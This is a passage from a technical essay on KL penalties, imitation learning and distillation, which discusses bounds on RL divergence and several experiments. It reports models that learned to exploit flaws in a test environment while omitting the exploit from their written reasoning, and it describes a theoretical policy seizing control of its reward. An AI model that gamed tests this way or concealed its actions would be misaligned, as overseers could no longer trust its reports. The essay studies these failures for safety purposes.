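The third premise is harder to apply to real systems because Solomonoff induction ignores running time, and a short program can take an astronomically long time to run. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it cannot give much probability to a far better planner's moves if it cannot work out what they are. The theorem is therefore less convincing about brilliant, dangerous plans than about bad behaviour that is simple to carry out. Cohen and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic,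 but they defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that its failure should make us wary as real systems become more careful.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

An experiment tested whether any of this happens in practice, using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, without further fine-tuning. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. The base model wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply's sentiment was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

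At first they applied a fixed penalty per token, as is common in industry, but they could not find a coefficient that worked. Once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when the coefficient was high enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They then built a network that kept the whole conversation within a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

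With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and empty turns use so few tokens that the agent can collect many of these scores in one conversation. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost none. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly its whole budget on the same switch, but only partly succeeded.

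GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher that had received less optimisation:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

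An agent with a budget of 10 nats can make an event certain only if the reference gives it a probability of at least e^(−10), or one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly answers a student's remarks with silence. They infer that the agent is more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data, although it is within 10 nats of the model. They did not check this against data, and the calculation is rough because the 10-nat agent was only partly silent.

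The experiment supports the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies simple behaviour that the reference model has not ruled out. It does not test Cohen and colleagues' premise that reward seeking itself has a short description, because silence would be simple whether or not it earned a high reward. The silence may also have a more ordinary cause. Language models tend to continue repeated patterns, so each empty turn makes another more likely. This known weakness of base models need not involve Bayesian doubt about what a teacher might do.

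### Why the total matters more than the average

Cohen and colleagues trained the agents further on longer conversations, of 512 tokens, without changing the total budgets. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the same budget allows less divergence per token in a longer conversation.

An agent that switches to silence diverges from the reference mainly at the switch. If the switch adds 15 nats and later silence adds none, the average is 0.059 nats per token over 256 tokens and 0.00015 over 100,000. The longer transcript appears closer to the reference by this measure, although more of it is silence. Agents with the same average can also behave differently. Totals of 10 nats over 256 tokens and 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but the agent with the 20-nat total was silent more often.

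This matters for agents on long tasks. Over 100,000 tokens, an allowance of 0.001 nats per token would let a policy guarantee an event that has probability e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44, under the reference model.

### Total variation is a weaker limit

Cohen and colleagues also find that a limit on total variation fails even when the reference is the trusted person's exact behaviour. They prove that the best policy within such a limit raises the probability only of actions that lead to the highest expected reward. If it raised the probability of any other action, moving some of that increase to a reward-optimal action would raise the expected reward without increasing the total variation.

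In a simple example, a person follows a careful plan 60% of the time and a hasty one 40% of the time, and never seizes control of the reward. The expected rewards are 0.6 for the careful plan, 0.5 for the hasty one and 1 for seizing control. If the policy must stay within a total variation distance of 0.1 from the person, the policy with the highest expected reward follows the careful plan 60% of the time, follows the hasty one 30% of the time and seizes control 10% of the time. Any finite limit on reverse KL from the person would prevent the policy from ever seizing control.

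KL's advantage is smaller with a learned reference, because a softmax model never assigns an action zero probability. A chi-squared penalty is stricter about rare events, but it also compares the policy with the imitator rather than with the person. If the imitator gives the same small probability to an action the person would never take and to one the person does occasionally take, the policy gets the same penalty for either.

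### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues instead propose changing the reference to the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which takes the minimum of its models' probabilities rather than their average. The imitator ranks its models of the person by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that model and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the leftover is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

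Take three models of how a person would act in a new situation:

| | Weight | Action A | Action B | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.39 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bayesian average | | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.001 |
| Minimum | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The Bayesian imitator assigns the harmful action a probability of one in a thousand, which reinforcement learning can then increase. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero probability because at least one plausible model does, and it requests help 20% of the time.

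If the true model of the person is among those the imitator keeps, the minimum over those models never exceeds the person's own probability for any action. Reverse KL has this probability in the denominator, so a policy's reverse KL from the pessimistic imitator is at least as large as its reverse KL from the person. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is therefore within b nats of the person, which is the safety guarantee. The imitator keeps the true model forever with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times that model's initial weight.

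This guarantee requires the imitator to have included the true model from the beginning, and developers have to estimate that model's starting weight to choose α. A small α is safer but keeps more models on the list, so they disagree more often and the imitator asks more questions. The questions still become rarer over time, because the sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, so that probability cannot stay above, say, 1%.

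Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million models of her choices and an α of 10^(−14). About 12,300 of the 32,768 time steps called for a recommendation. The imitator queried her 487 times on average, or in about 4% of those steps. No client left in any of the 20 runs. However, the imitator's starting set included the true model by design, and the clients' tastes never changed.

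The reward-seeking policy must also be allowed to stop. In the example above, the minimums add up to 0.8, so a policy that always acts has a reverse KL of at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, at this step alone. If the models disagree completely, every action has probability zero and any choice has an infinite penalty, so the policy has to hand the decision back to a person.

Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with the pessimistic imitator because nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. They also expect the method to limit what a highly capable system can achieve.

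In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter argued that the plan seems to work until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that imitation may generalise to new situations about as well as reward does. The first thought reward generalises further, because people can reward a win at chess or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the intermediate steps. I find this a convincing objection to using the method for superhuman work, but it doesn't affect the safety proof.

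Related proposals make an agent cautious about what it has not ruled out. Bengio et al. (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, search for cautious but plausible hypotheses to bound the probability of harm, so that a system could reject actions whose bound is too high. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, change the agent's beliefs about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large loss, −L, possible. After a long run of high rewards, a novel scheme therefore risks, in the agent's view, a large loss for little gain. If L is 1,000, a 0.1% chance of that loss outweighs any reward the agent could gain in one step.

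### Limiting how much more likely any action can become

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers, an older way to limit reward seeking. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of this work, describes the method. A quantiliser ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. The base distribution might describe how likely a person is to take each action.

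A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so if costs are never negative, its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.01, it can raise an action's probability from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A policy that only has to stay within 4.6 nats could take the same action 38% of the time. Two policies with the same KL can carry very different risks because a KL limit restricts only the average log-ratio of new to base probabilities, while a quantiliser limits the ratio for every action.

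Taylor also proved that quantilising is optimal among strategies with this guarantee. The forum post *Explained simply* says this applies when "you don't know anything about the true cost function" except its expected size under the base policy. The post adds that best-of-N sampling, which can make an answer at most N times as likely, is almost as good and simpler to implement.

The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many choices in a row. Ten choices with q = 0.1 can make a sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the method's weaknesses, along with its dependence on the base distribution. Learning the base distribution brings back the original problem, because if an imitator gives a harmful action a probability of one in a thousand, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 can take it 10% of the time, even if the person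 never would. With the pessimistic imitator as the base, the factor of 1/q would apply to the person's own probabilities.

### Does the penalty restrain plans or only wording?

An ordinary KL penalty plausibly prevents extreme plans in practice, even if the theorems allow them. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries. If training draws ten million answers and a plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each, there is a 99% chance that it never appears, however high its reward. The penalty helps keep such plans rare, and common training algorithms also limit how far each update can move the model.

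This protection can weaken when developers train in stages, because they may use the model from the previous stage as the new reference. A limit on each update then does not limit the total change. If an event starts with a probability of one in a million and each stage has a limit of 0.1 nats, the event's probability can rise to 1.2% after one stage, 9% after two and 24% after three. A single limit of 0.3 nats from the original model would have held it to about 3%.

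A second objection is that the KL penalty mostly constrains wording. It is summed over tokens, and a harmful plan may need only a few that are unlikely under the reference model. After those tokens, text that carries out the plan may be the most likely continuation under the reference model too, in which case it adds almost no penalty.

In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published evidence for this in *Preliminary investigation*. They trained open models of 32 billion parameters on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The test environment had three known flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem. In the instructions, they described the flaws and asked the models not to exploit them.

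The models learned to exploit the flaws with or without a KL penalty. The penalty mainly affected the reasoning they wrote before their code. In three repeated runs with Olmo-3-32b, the models trained with a penalty more often exploited a flaw without mentioning it in their reasoning. With Qwen-2.5-32b, this mismatch was already common without the penalty and rose to nearly 100% with it. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the model could find the exploit without written reasoning, so the reward did not counteract the penalty's pressure towards ordinary-looking reasoning. Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the mismatch.

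The penalty was weak, at β = 0.02, and made up about 2% to 3% of the training loss. With this β, if one behaviour earns 1 more unit of reward than another, the reward-tilted target multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e⁵⁰. A stronger penalty might have prevented the exploits. The reference model's prompt also described the exploits, so using them was hardly an extreme plan. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on a typical penalty to stop easy cheating, but it doesn't show how well a penalty restrains plans that the reference model would almost never produce.

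One suggestion in the discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* was to apply the penalty at several scales, so that both the individual tokens and a summary of the conversation would have to look normal. But a summary computed from the text cannot have a larger KL than the text itself, because grouping texts together never creates a difference between the two distributions. The idea could help only if developers compared the summaries with a separate, more accurate model of how people behave at that level.

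Developers differ on whether to include a penalty. Golechha and colleagues report that most open pipelines for advanced models, including those of DeepSeek and Kimi, apply a reverse KL penalty, or a nearly equivalent term, to each token. DAPO, a popular training recipe for reasoning models, leaves it out by default. The developers of the leading closed models do not disclose whether they use one.

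Developers who keep the penalty may also have changed how it works. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, OpenAI's early code from 2019 adjusted β during training, raising it when the measured KL exceeded a target and lowering it when the KL fell short. The current version of open-instruct, an open training library, uses a fixed β of 0.05. A fixed coefficient doesn't hold the total divergence near a chosen value, so the divergence can grow as long as the extra reward outweighs the penalty. It grew uncontrollably in this way in the first agents that Cohen and colleagues trained, so they switched to a budget.

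## Matching only on the inputs seen in training

A divergence is an average over prompts and prefixes, so a model's behaviour on rare inputs barely affects it, and behaviour on inputs missing from the average doesn't affect it at all. Suppose a model matches the bridge transcripts exactly in English, but in Welsh it gives the right year with probability 0.05, says "I don't know" with probability 0.05 and gives a wrong year with probability 0.90. The forward KL on a Welsh prompt is 1.81 nats, but if one training prompt in 10,000 is in Welsh, this adds only 0.00018 nats to the average.

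Developers can collect more prompts in a language such as Welsh, but it is harder to collect the inputs that a model creates for itself. A language model's earlier output becomes part of its input, and a robot's actions determine where it will be next, so a small mismatch with the target distribution can lead to inputs that training never covered.

### How one mistake leads to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of a task's length. A short version of the argument, for an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, goes as follows:

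1. Over T steps, the learner disagrees with the expert in an average fraction ε of the states the expert visits. If εₜ is the error rate at step t, these rates add up to Tε.
2. Until its first mistake, the learner visits only states that the expert would have visited. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
3. After that mistake, the learner may be in states where training placed no limit on its errors. If each step can cost at most one unit, it can lose at most T units.
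4. The expected extra cost is at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

Suppose a learner steers off the road once in 1,000 steps and never returns. On average, it spends 4.9 steps off the road in a 100-step drive, 18.8 in a 200-step drive and 368 in a 1,000-step drive. A test on the expert's own drives would give an error rate of 0.1% whatever their length.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula. A model that is right 99% of the time when it receives the correct previous output can make about 29 mistakes in 100 outputs when it receives its own previous output instead.

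The remedy is to ask the expert about the states the learner reaches. Ross and Bagnell did this over several rounds in which the learner gradually took over from the expert. The later paper simplified the procedure into an algorithm called DAgger:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a learner on those states and actions.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
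4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new learner on the whole collection.
5. Repeat, and keep the learner that does best in validation.

To see why this helps, suppose the learner acts for some number of steps and the expert then takes over. Delaying the handover by one step changes the outcome only if the learner makes a mistake at that step, which happens with an average probability of ε in the states the learner visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Delaying the handover one step at a time, until the learner acts for all T steps, then adds at most uTε to the cost. If the expert can always return to the road at a cost of five units, a learner with an error rate of 0.001 adds at most 0.5 units over 100 steps.

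The improvement depends on the expert's ability to recover. If a wrong turn leads off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. Also, ε now measures errors in the learner's states, where the right action may be harder to learn. DAgger's guarantee is relative to the best single policy for all the states collected, so it is weak if no available policy imitates the expert well in them. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

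### When demonstrations are enough

The quadratic bound starts from an error rate per step, but the log loss over a whole demonstration gives a better bound. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the expert's choices have zero entropy, so this loss equals the forward KL, K. The learner then follows the expert from start to finish with probability at least e⁻ᴷ, because the exponential is convex. Its extra cost is therefore at most T(1 − e⁻ᴷ), which is no more than TK.

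If every step adds ε to the loss, K is Tε and the quadratic growth returns. But K need not grow with the length of the task. Suppose the developers choose among N candidate policies that include the expert's, and each candidate applies the same rule at every step. The expert's policy predicts all the demonstrated actions with certainty, so the candidate with the lowest log loss must do so too. If a candidate would depart from the expert in more than a fraction p of demonstrations, the chance that it predicts n of them perfectly is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate departs from the expert in at most a fraction ln(N/δ)/n of demonstrations.

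With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, this fraction is 0.18%, whether a demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand. The extra cost is then proportional to T, and the learner doesn't have to ask the expert any questions.

The result depends on the expert's policy being among the candidates and on the same rule applying at every step. If the developers learn a separate rule for each step, ln N and K both grow in proportion to T. Human writers also do not always choose the same word, and no network reproduces them exactly. Log loss avoids quadratic growth only when training makes the total loss over the whole sequence small, which is much harder than making the average loss per token small.

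### Texts that drift as they get longer

Suppose a model copies human writing perfectly, except that at each token it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching permanently to random tokens. Its forward KL is about 0.001 nats per token, because the human text in the test set never contains such a switch. After 1,000 tokens, 63% of the model's own texts have switched to random tokens. If human writing has an entropy of 3 nats per token and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the model's average entropy at that point is about 7.9 nats per token.

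Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, give a general bound. If the forward KL averages at most ε nats per token over texts of T tokens, and the vocabulary has M tokens, then the model's loss on human text and the entropy per token of its own text differ by at most

√(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T)

The bound applies after the model is smoothed slightly to rule out extremely small probabilities. With ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and M = 50,000, the bound is 15.3 nats. A distribution over 50,000 tokens can have at most 10.8 nats of entropy, so the bound excludes nothing. Braverman and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved in the worst case.

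They also found the gap in real models. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss per word, is roughly the number of words that seem plausible at each point. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but the corresponding figure for its own long texts was 61.2.

This drift is only slightly smaller in larger models when they write ordinary prose. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested base models from four families, with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The difference between the entropy of their text and their loss on human text grew as the text got longer. According to the fitted curves, making a model ten times larger reduced the average difference by about 11% for prose, but by half for code.

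Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that derails whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. In their two prose datasets, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, near the measured value. The match is encouraging, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the explanation.

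Chatbots rarely drift into nonsense like this, even in long answers, partly because developers change the distribution after pretraining in ways that make it match human text less closely. Sampling software often excludes unlikely tokens, which makes text more stable but less varied. Instruction tuning similarly lowers entropy and raises the loss on human text. Cao and colleagues found that entropy had become too low in the largest models.

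In principle, a model could avoid this trade-off. Cao and colleagues prove that adjusting each token's probability according to the entropy of the text that would follow can correct the drift without raising the loss. Their procedure is impractical and requires accurate predictions of future entropy. Ahmed and Singh developed a usable method that looks a limited number of tokens ahead, described in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026). They report better results on creative writing, summarisation and mathematics than with common methods that cut off unlikely tokens.

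### Asking a teacher to continue a mistake

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models by having the teacher predict the next token after each prefix of the student's text. Like DAgger, it relies on a teacher that can recover from the student's mistakes. Suppose a student writes "7 × 8 = 54, so the total is 60". After "54", the teacher could either continue as if the number were correct or interrupt with a word such as "Wait".

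Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, call this prefix failure. A prefix has failed if it contains an error and cannot lead to the correct solution without a retraction. They argue that the teacher's distribution then has two peaks, one for continuing and one for correcting. Forward KL pushes the student strongly towards a correction it would almost never write, while reverse KL gives most weight to the continuation it is already likely to write.

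Even a perfect teacher would teach only part of the correction. After "54", it might predict "Wait", but the student's text is already fixed, and the next prefix is "54, so", where the teacher predicts "Wait" again. The teacher never predicts what should come after "Wait", because the student never wrote that word. The student is repeatedly trained to interrupt itself, but never on a complete correction. Jiang and colleagues accept that this training can still help, since interrupting may lead a capable student to correct itself.

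Their method changes the text instead of the loss:

1. The student writes a solution.
2. The teacher reads it and writes a revised version.
3. The student trains on the teacher's next-token distributions along the revised version, using forward KL.

The revision should stay close to what the student might write. Jiang and colleagues express this by requiring the student to give the revised text a positive probability, but a softmax model gives every text a positive probability. Any closeness must therefore come from the teacher's tendency to reuse the student's solution, which the requirement does not enforce.

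They used Qwen3-8B to teach two smaller students and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.4% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 25.3% | 35.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Distillation on revised solutions | 26.9% | 37.9% |

The revised solutions helped, but the advantage over reinforcement learning with a similar budget was less than one point. On three code benchmarks, the average advantage was 1.2 points for the smaller student and 1.0 for the larger. The benefit was larger with repeated attempts. On AMOBench, a difficult set of competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 53.8% at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 46.7% after ordinary distillation.

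These gains are consistent with prefix failure, but training on better solutions could help a student even if faulty prefixes had done little harm. The teacher's revisions were correct more often than the originals, and they were shorter even when the original was already correct. In a related test, Jiang and colleagues kept only correct solutions from up to eight attempts by the student. This also improved results, but even with eight attempts it did not do as well as revising, and it took 7.8 times as long.

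### When the loss stops falling

Comparing the student and teacher on the student's own text doesn't ensure that training will make the student match the teacher. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained students for 200 updates with each of seven teachers. Two teachers were copies of the student with further reinforcement learning, and the other five were larger models.

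| Student | Teacher | Loss at start | Lowest loss | Accuracy gain (points) | Share of accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, code | Same model after more reinforcement learning | 0.120 | 0.001 | 7.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | Qwen3-14B | 0.136 | 0.081 | 0.8 | 13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 0.263 | 0.092 | 22.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 0.099 | 0.069 | 2.1 | 14% |
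| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | Same model after more reinforcement learning | 0.455 | 0.017 | 12.0 | 71% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | Skywork-7B | 0.210 | 0.131 | 6.3 | 20% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | R1-Distill-7B | 0.136 | 0.089 | 2.8 | 16% |

The initial divergence did not predict which teacher the student could match. R1-Distill-1.5B began more than three times as far from its own retrained copy as from R1-Distill-7B, yet ended much closer to the copy. A retrained copy has the same architecture as the student, so some setting of the student's parameters reproduces it exactly, but there may be no such setting for a larger teacher.

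An incomplete match can still be worthwhile. The largest gain in the table, 22.8 points, came from a larger teacher whose loss stopped falling early. The student started about 48 points less accurate than that teacher, so closing less than half of the gap was still a large improvement.

To study the plateaus, Zhao and colleagues wrote how fast the loss falls as a product of two factors. One is the size of the gradient relative to the remaining loss. The other depends on how updates change the text the student writes, an effect that ordinary training code ignores. If each update leads the student to prefixes where it agrees less with the teacher, the loss can stop falling even though the gradient is not zero.

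In the runs Zhao and colleagues analysed with larger teachers, the estimated gradient signal fell by about a factor of ten while more than 60% of the loss remained. This describes the plateau, but they say their measurements cannot show why the gradient weakened. Sampling noise also affects the estimate. They tested some simple remedies. In one student, using the full vocabulary or eight answers per prompt made little difference. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers before distillation did not improve final accuracy with either of the two larger teachers they tried it with.

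One hypothesis is that the students adapted too little to match a different kind of model, since their parameters changed by less than 0.1% in all of the runs. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, under certain regularity conditions, distillation reduces the loss when the teacher's parameters are close enough to the student's. That result would fit the success of the retrained copies.

### What the student's own text can fail to show

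*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) examines how much a developer can learn from a limited number of texts when no student matches the teacher exactly. It shows that choosing the student with the lowest loss on text from earlier students can fail, even with unlimited data.

Suppose two candidate students attempt a two-step task. The first step can lead to a difficult state, which the teacher enters once in a million attempts. The good student enters it equally rarely, but its reverse KL from the teacher in that state is 20 nats. The bad student enters the state half the time and then matches the teacher perfectly.

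| | Good student | Bad student |
|---|---|---|
| True reverse KL from the teacher | 0.00002 | 6.2 |
| Loss on the bad student's attempts | 10 | 6.2 |

If training starts with the bad student, half of its attempts reach the difficult state. The good student looks worse on those attempts, so training keeps the bad one. Collecting more of the bad student's attempts gives the same result.

Liu and colleagues correct this by giving a prefix less weight if the candidate would reach it less often than the student that produced it did. They also cap the total loss on each attempt so that a few extreme cases cannot decide the result. In the example, the good student's loss in the difficult state gets a weight of two in a million, and the revised comparison favours that student.

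This example shows that using text from the current student is not enough for a general guarantee, because that text may contain little information about a better student. It does not show that ordinary distillation gets stuck in this way, because it involves a choice between complete policies, while a neural network changes gradually and its attempts change with it.

Liu and colleagues prove that text from the teacher and text from the student allow the same best possible rate of learning, up to constant factors, when the student sees the teacher's full next-token distribution. If the student sees only the probability of the token that appears in the text, its own text can be much less informative than the teacher's, because it may not contain the tokens that the teacher makes likely. In the worst case, the number of attempts needed with the student's text can grow almost in proportion to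 the number of possible tokens.

These guarantees are consistent with errors compounding, because they assume a limit on how much more likely a student can make any whole text than the teacher does. That limit may grow with the length of the text. If a student can make each token up to 1% more likely than the teacher does, it can make a text of 1,000 tokens about 21,000 times as likely.

### Copying an action without its cause

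More data of the same kind cannot correct an imitator that has learned the wrong reason for an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the light can learn to brake whenever it is on. This rule predicts the driver's actions well, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago.

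Suppose the driver brakes once every 200 video frames and holds the brake for 20 frames. An imitator that follows the light is wrong in two of those 200 frames, when the driver starts braking and when the driver releases the brake, so its error rate is 1%. Another imitator watches the road for pedestrians and misjudges 2% of frames. Training therefore favours the imitator that follows the light, which also scores better on new recordings of the same driver. But when that imitator drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never brakes.

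Removing the light from the video would improve the driving, even though it would make the predictions less accurate, but developers often do not know which inputs to remove. De Haan and colleagues train a policy that can work with different subsets of the inputs, then find the right subset by asking the expert about selected states or by letting the policy act and observing its reward. DAgger can also expose the problem, because once the imitator is driving, the expert will label frames in which a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off.

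A related error arises when the expert knows something the imitator cannot see. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) points out that a sequence model can then treat its own action as evidence of what the expert knew, and calls the result a delusion.

Suppose 70% of patients have infection A and 30% have infection B. Doctors see a laboratory result that is missing from the written records, and they prescribe the matching drug 95% of the time. The records therefore show drug A for 68% of patients and drug B for 32%. A model trained on the records matches these proportions exactly, but it has no laboratory result, so its choice of drug does not depend on the patient's infection.

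| | After the model prescribes drug A | After the model prescribes drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability that the drug is right | 97.8% | 89.1% |
| Actual probability that the drug is right | 70% | 30% |

On average, the model predicts that it will be right 95% of the time, like the doctors, but it is right only 57% of the time. Always prescribing drug A would be right 70% of the time. The forward KL from the records to the model can still be zero, because the model has correctly learned what a prescription means when a doctor writes it.

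Later evidence may not correct the mistake quickly. Suppose a fever persists in 10% of patients given the right drug and 80% of those given the wrong one. If the model prescribes drug B and the fever persists, it still gives infection B a probability of 50%, because it treats its own prescription as strong evidence for that infection. Without that false evidence, the probability would be 5%.

The correct calculation treats the model's action as an intervention, a choice that affects what happens next but reveals nothing about hidden facts. The model should still learn from the fever, but not from having chosen drug B. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach this distinction if the model takes the actions and an expert shows what they would have done instead. Doctors who know the laboratory result would often reject drug B after the model has prescribed it, so the model would learn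 that its own prescriptions are poor evidence of that result.

The same issue matters in on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher sees a worked solution that the student does not. A confident step is much stronger evidence of correctness in text written with the solution in view than in text the student wrote alone. Training on the student's own text can teach it to rely less on confident steps it wrote without the solution.

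### Similar actions with different consequences

A policy can choose almost the same actions as its reference in every state and still spend its time in very different states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make this point in *Correlated Proxies*, which studies how to stop reinforcement learning from exploiting a flawed reward.

Suppose a reference controller opens a flood valve with probability one in 100,000 at each step, and nobody can close the valve afterwards. A second controller opens it with probability one in 1,000. The reverse KL between their actions is only 0.0036 nats per step while the valve is closed, and zero once it is open. After 1,000 steps, the valve is open in 63% of the second controller's runs but only 1% of the reference's. Over those steps, the valve is open on average 37% of the time under the second controller, compared with 0.5% under the reference.

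Large differences in actions can also be harmless. If two buttons do the same thing and the reference presses them equally often, a controller that always uses one of them differs from the reference by 0.69 nats at every step. A penalty on actions would be far larger for this controller than for the one that floods the building.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the divergence between the shares of time the two policies spend in each state. They use the chi-squared divergence, which is about 27 in the valve example.

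Their analysis assumes that the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation r in the situations the reference policy visits. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference. The proxy reward then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average remainder can change by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and so

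gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared of 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. If chi-squared is 1, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any true gain. The guarantee depends on the assumed correlation as much as on the penalty. If the proxy is unrelated to the true reward in familiar situations, there is no reason to expect any improvement.

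Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin treatment, and in RLHF for a language model. They also used a small grid world in which a robot should water tomatoes but can instead make dry tomatoes appear watered. They report that penalising the chi-squared divergence between distributions of visited states prevented reward exploitation better than the usual KL penalty on actions.

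The method is harder to apply than an action penalty. Developers can compute the KL divergence between the two policies' actions directly from their action probabilities, but there is no formula for how often either policy visits a state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator to tell the two policies' states apart and use it to estimate the penalty. Developers have to keep training the discriminator as the policy changes, and if it misses an important difference, the penalty will be too small.

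When a chatbot answers a single prompt, developers can treat the whole answer as one action. Comparing visited states is then no different from comparing answers, so any benefit comes from using chi-squared divergence, as in preference training. Distinguishing states from actions is more useful for an agent that edits files or operates machinery, where one command can change everything that follows.

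## Matching outputs without matching what produces them

Two models can give nearly the same outputs on every input developers test and still differ in what they can do after further training. A divergence compares only the models' outputs, while training changes their weights, the numbers a network computes with.

Suppose two models answer the question about the bridge with "I don't know" 99.3% of the time and with the right year 0.7% of the time. One never saw the year in training. The other learned the year before its developers trained it to stop giving that answer. The KL divergence between their answer distributions is zero, but a single example may be enough to make the second model give the year again.

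### Relearning Korean

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested a case like this with two language models of 100 million parameters. The reference model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The other model, the oracle, trained only on the English. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained the reference model to match the oracle's next-token distributions, using forward KL on both English and Korean text.
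2. They trained a new student with random starting weights to match the oracle in the same way.
3. They fine-tuned both students and the oracle on about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean text that the reference model had originally seen. They repeated this at ten learning rates and compared the fastest relearning.

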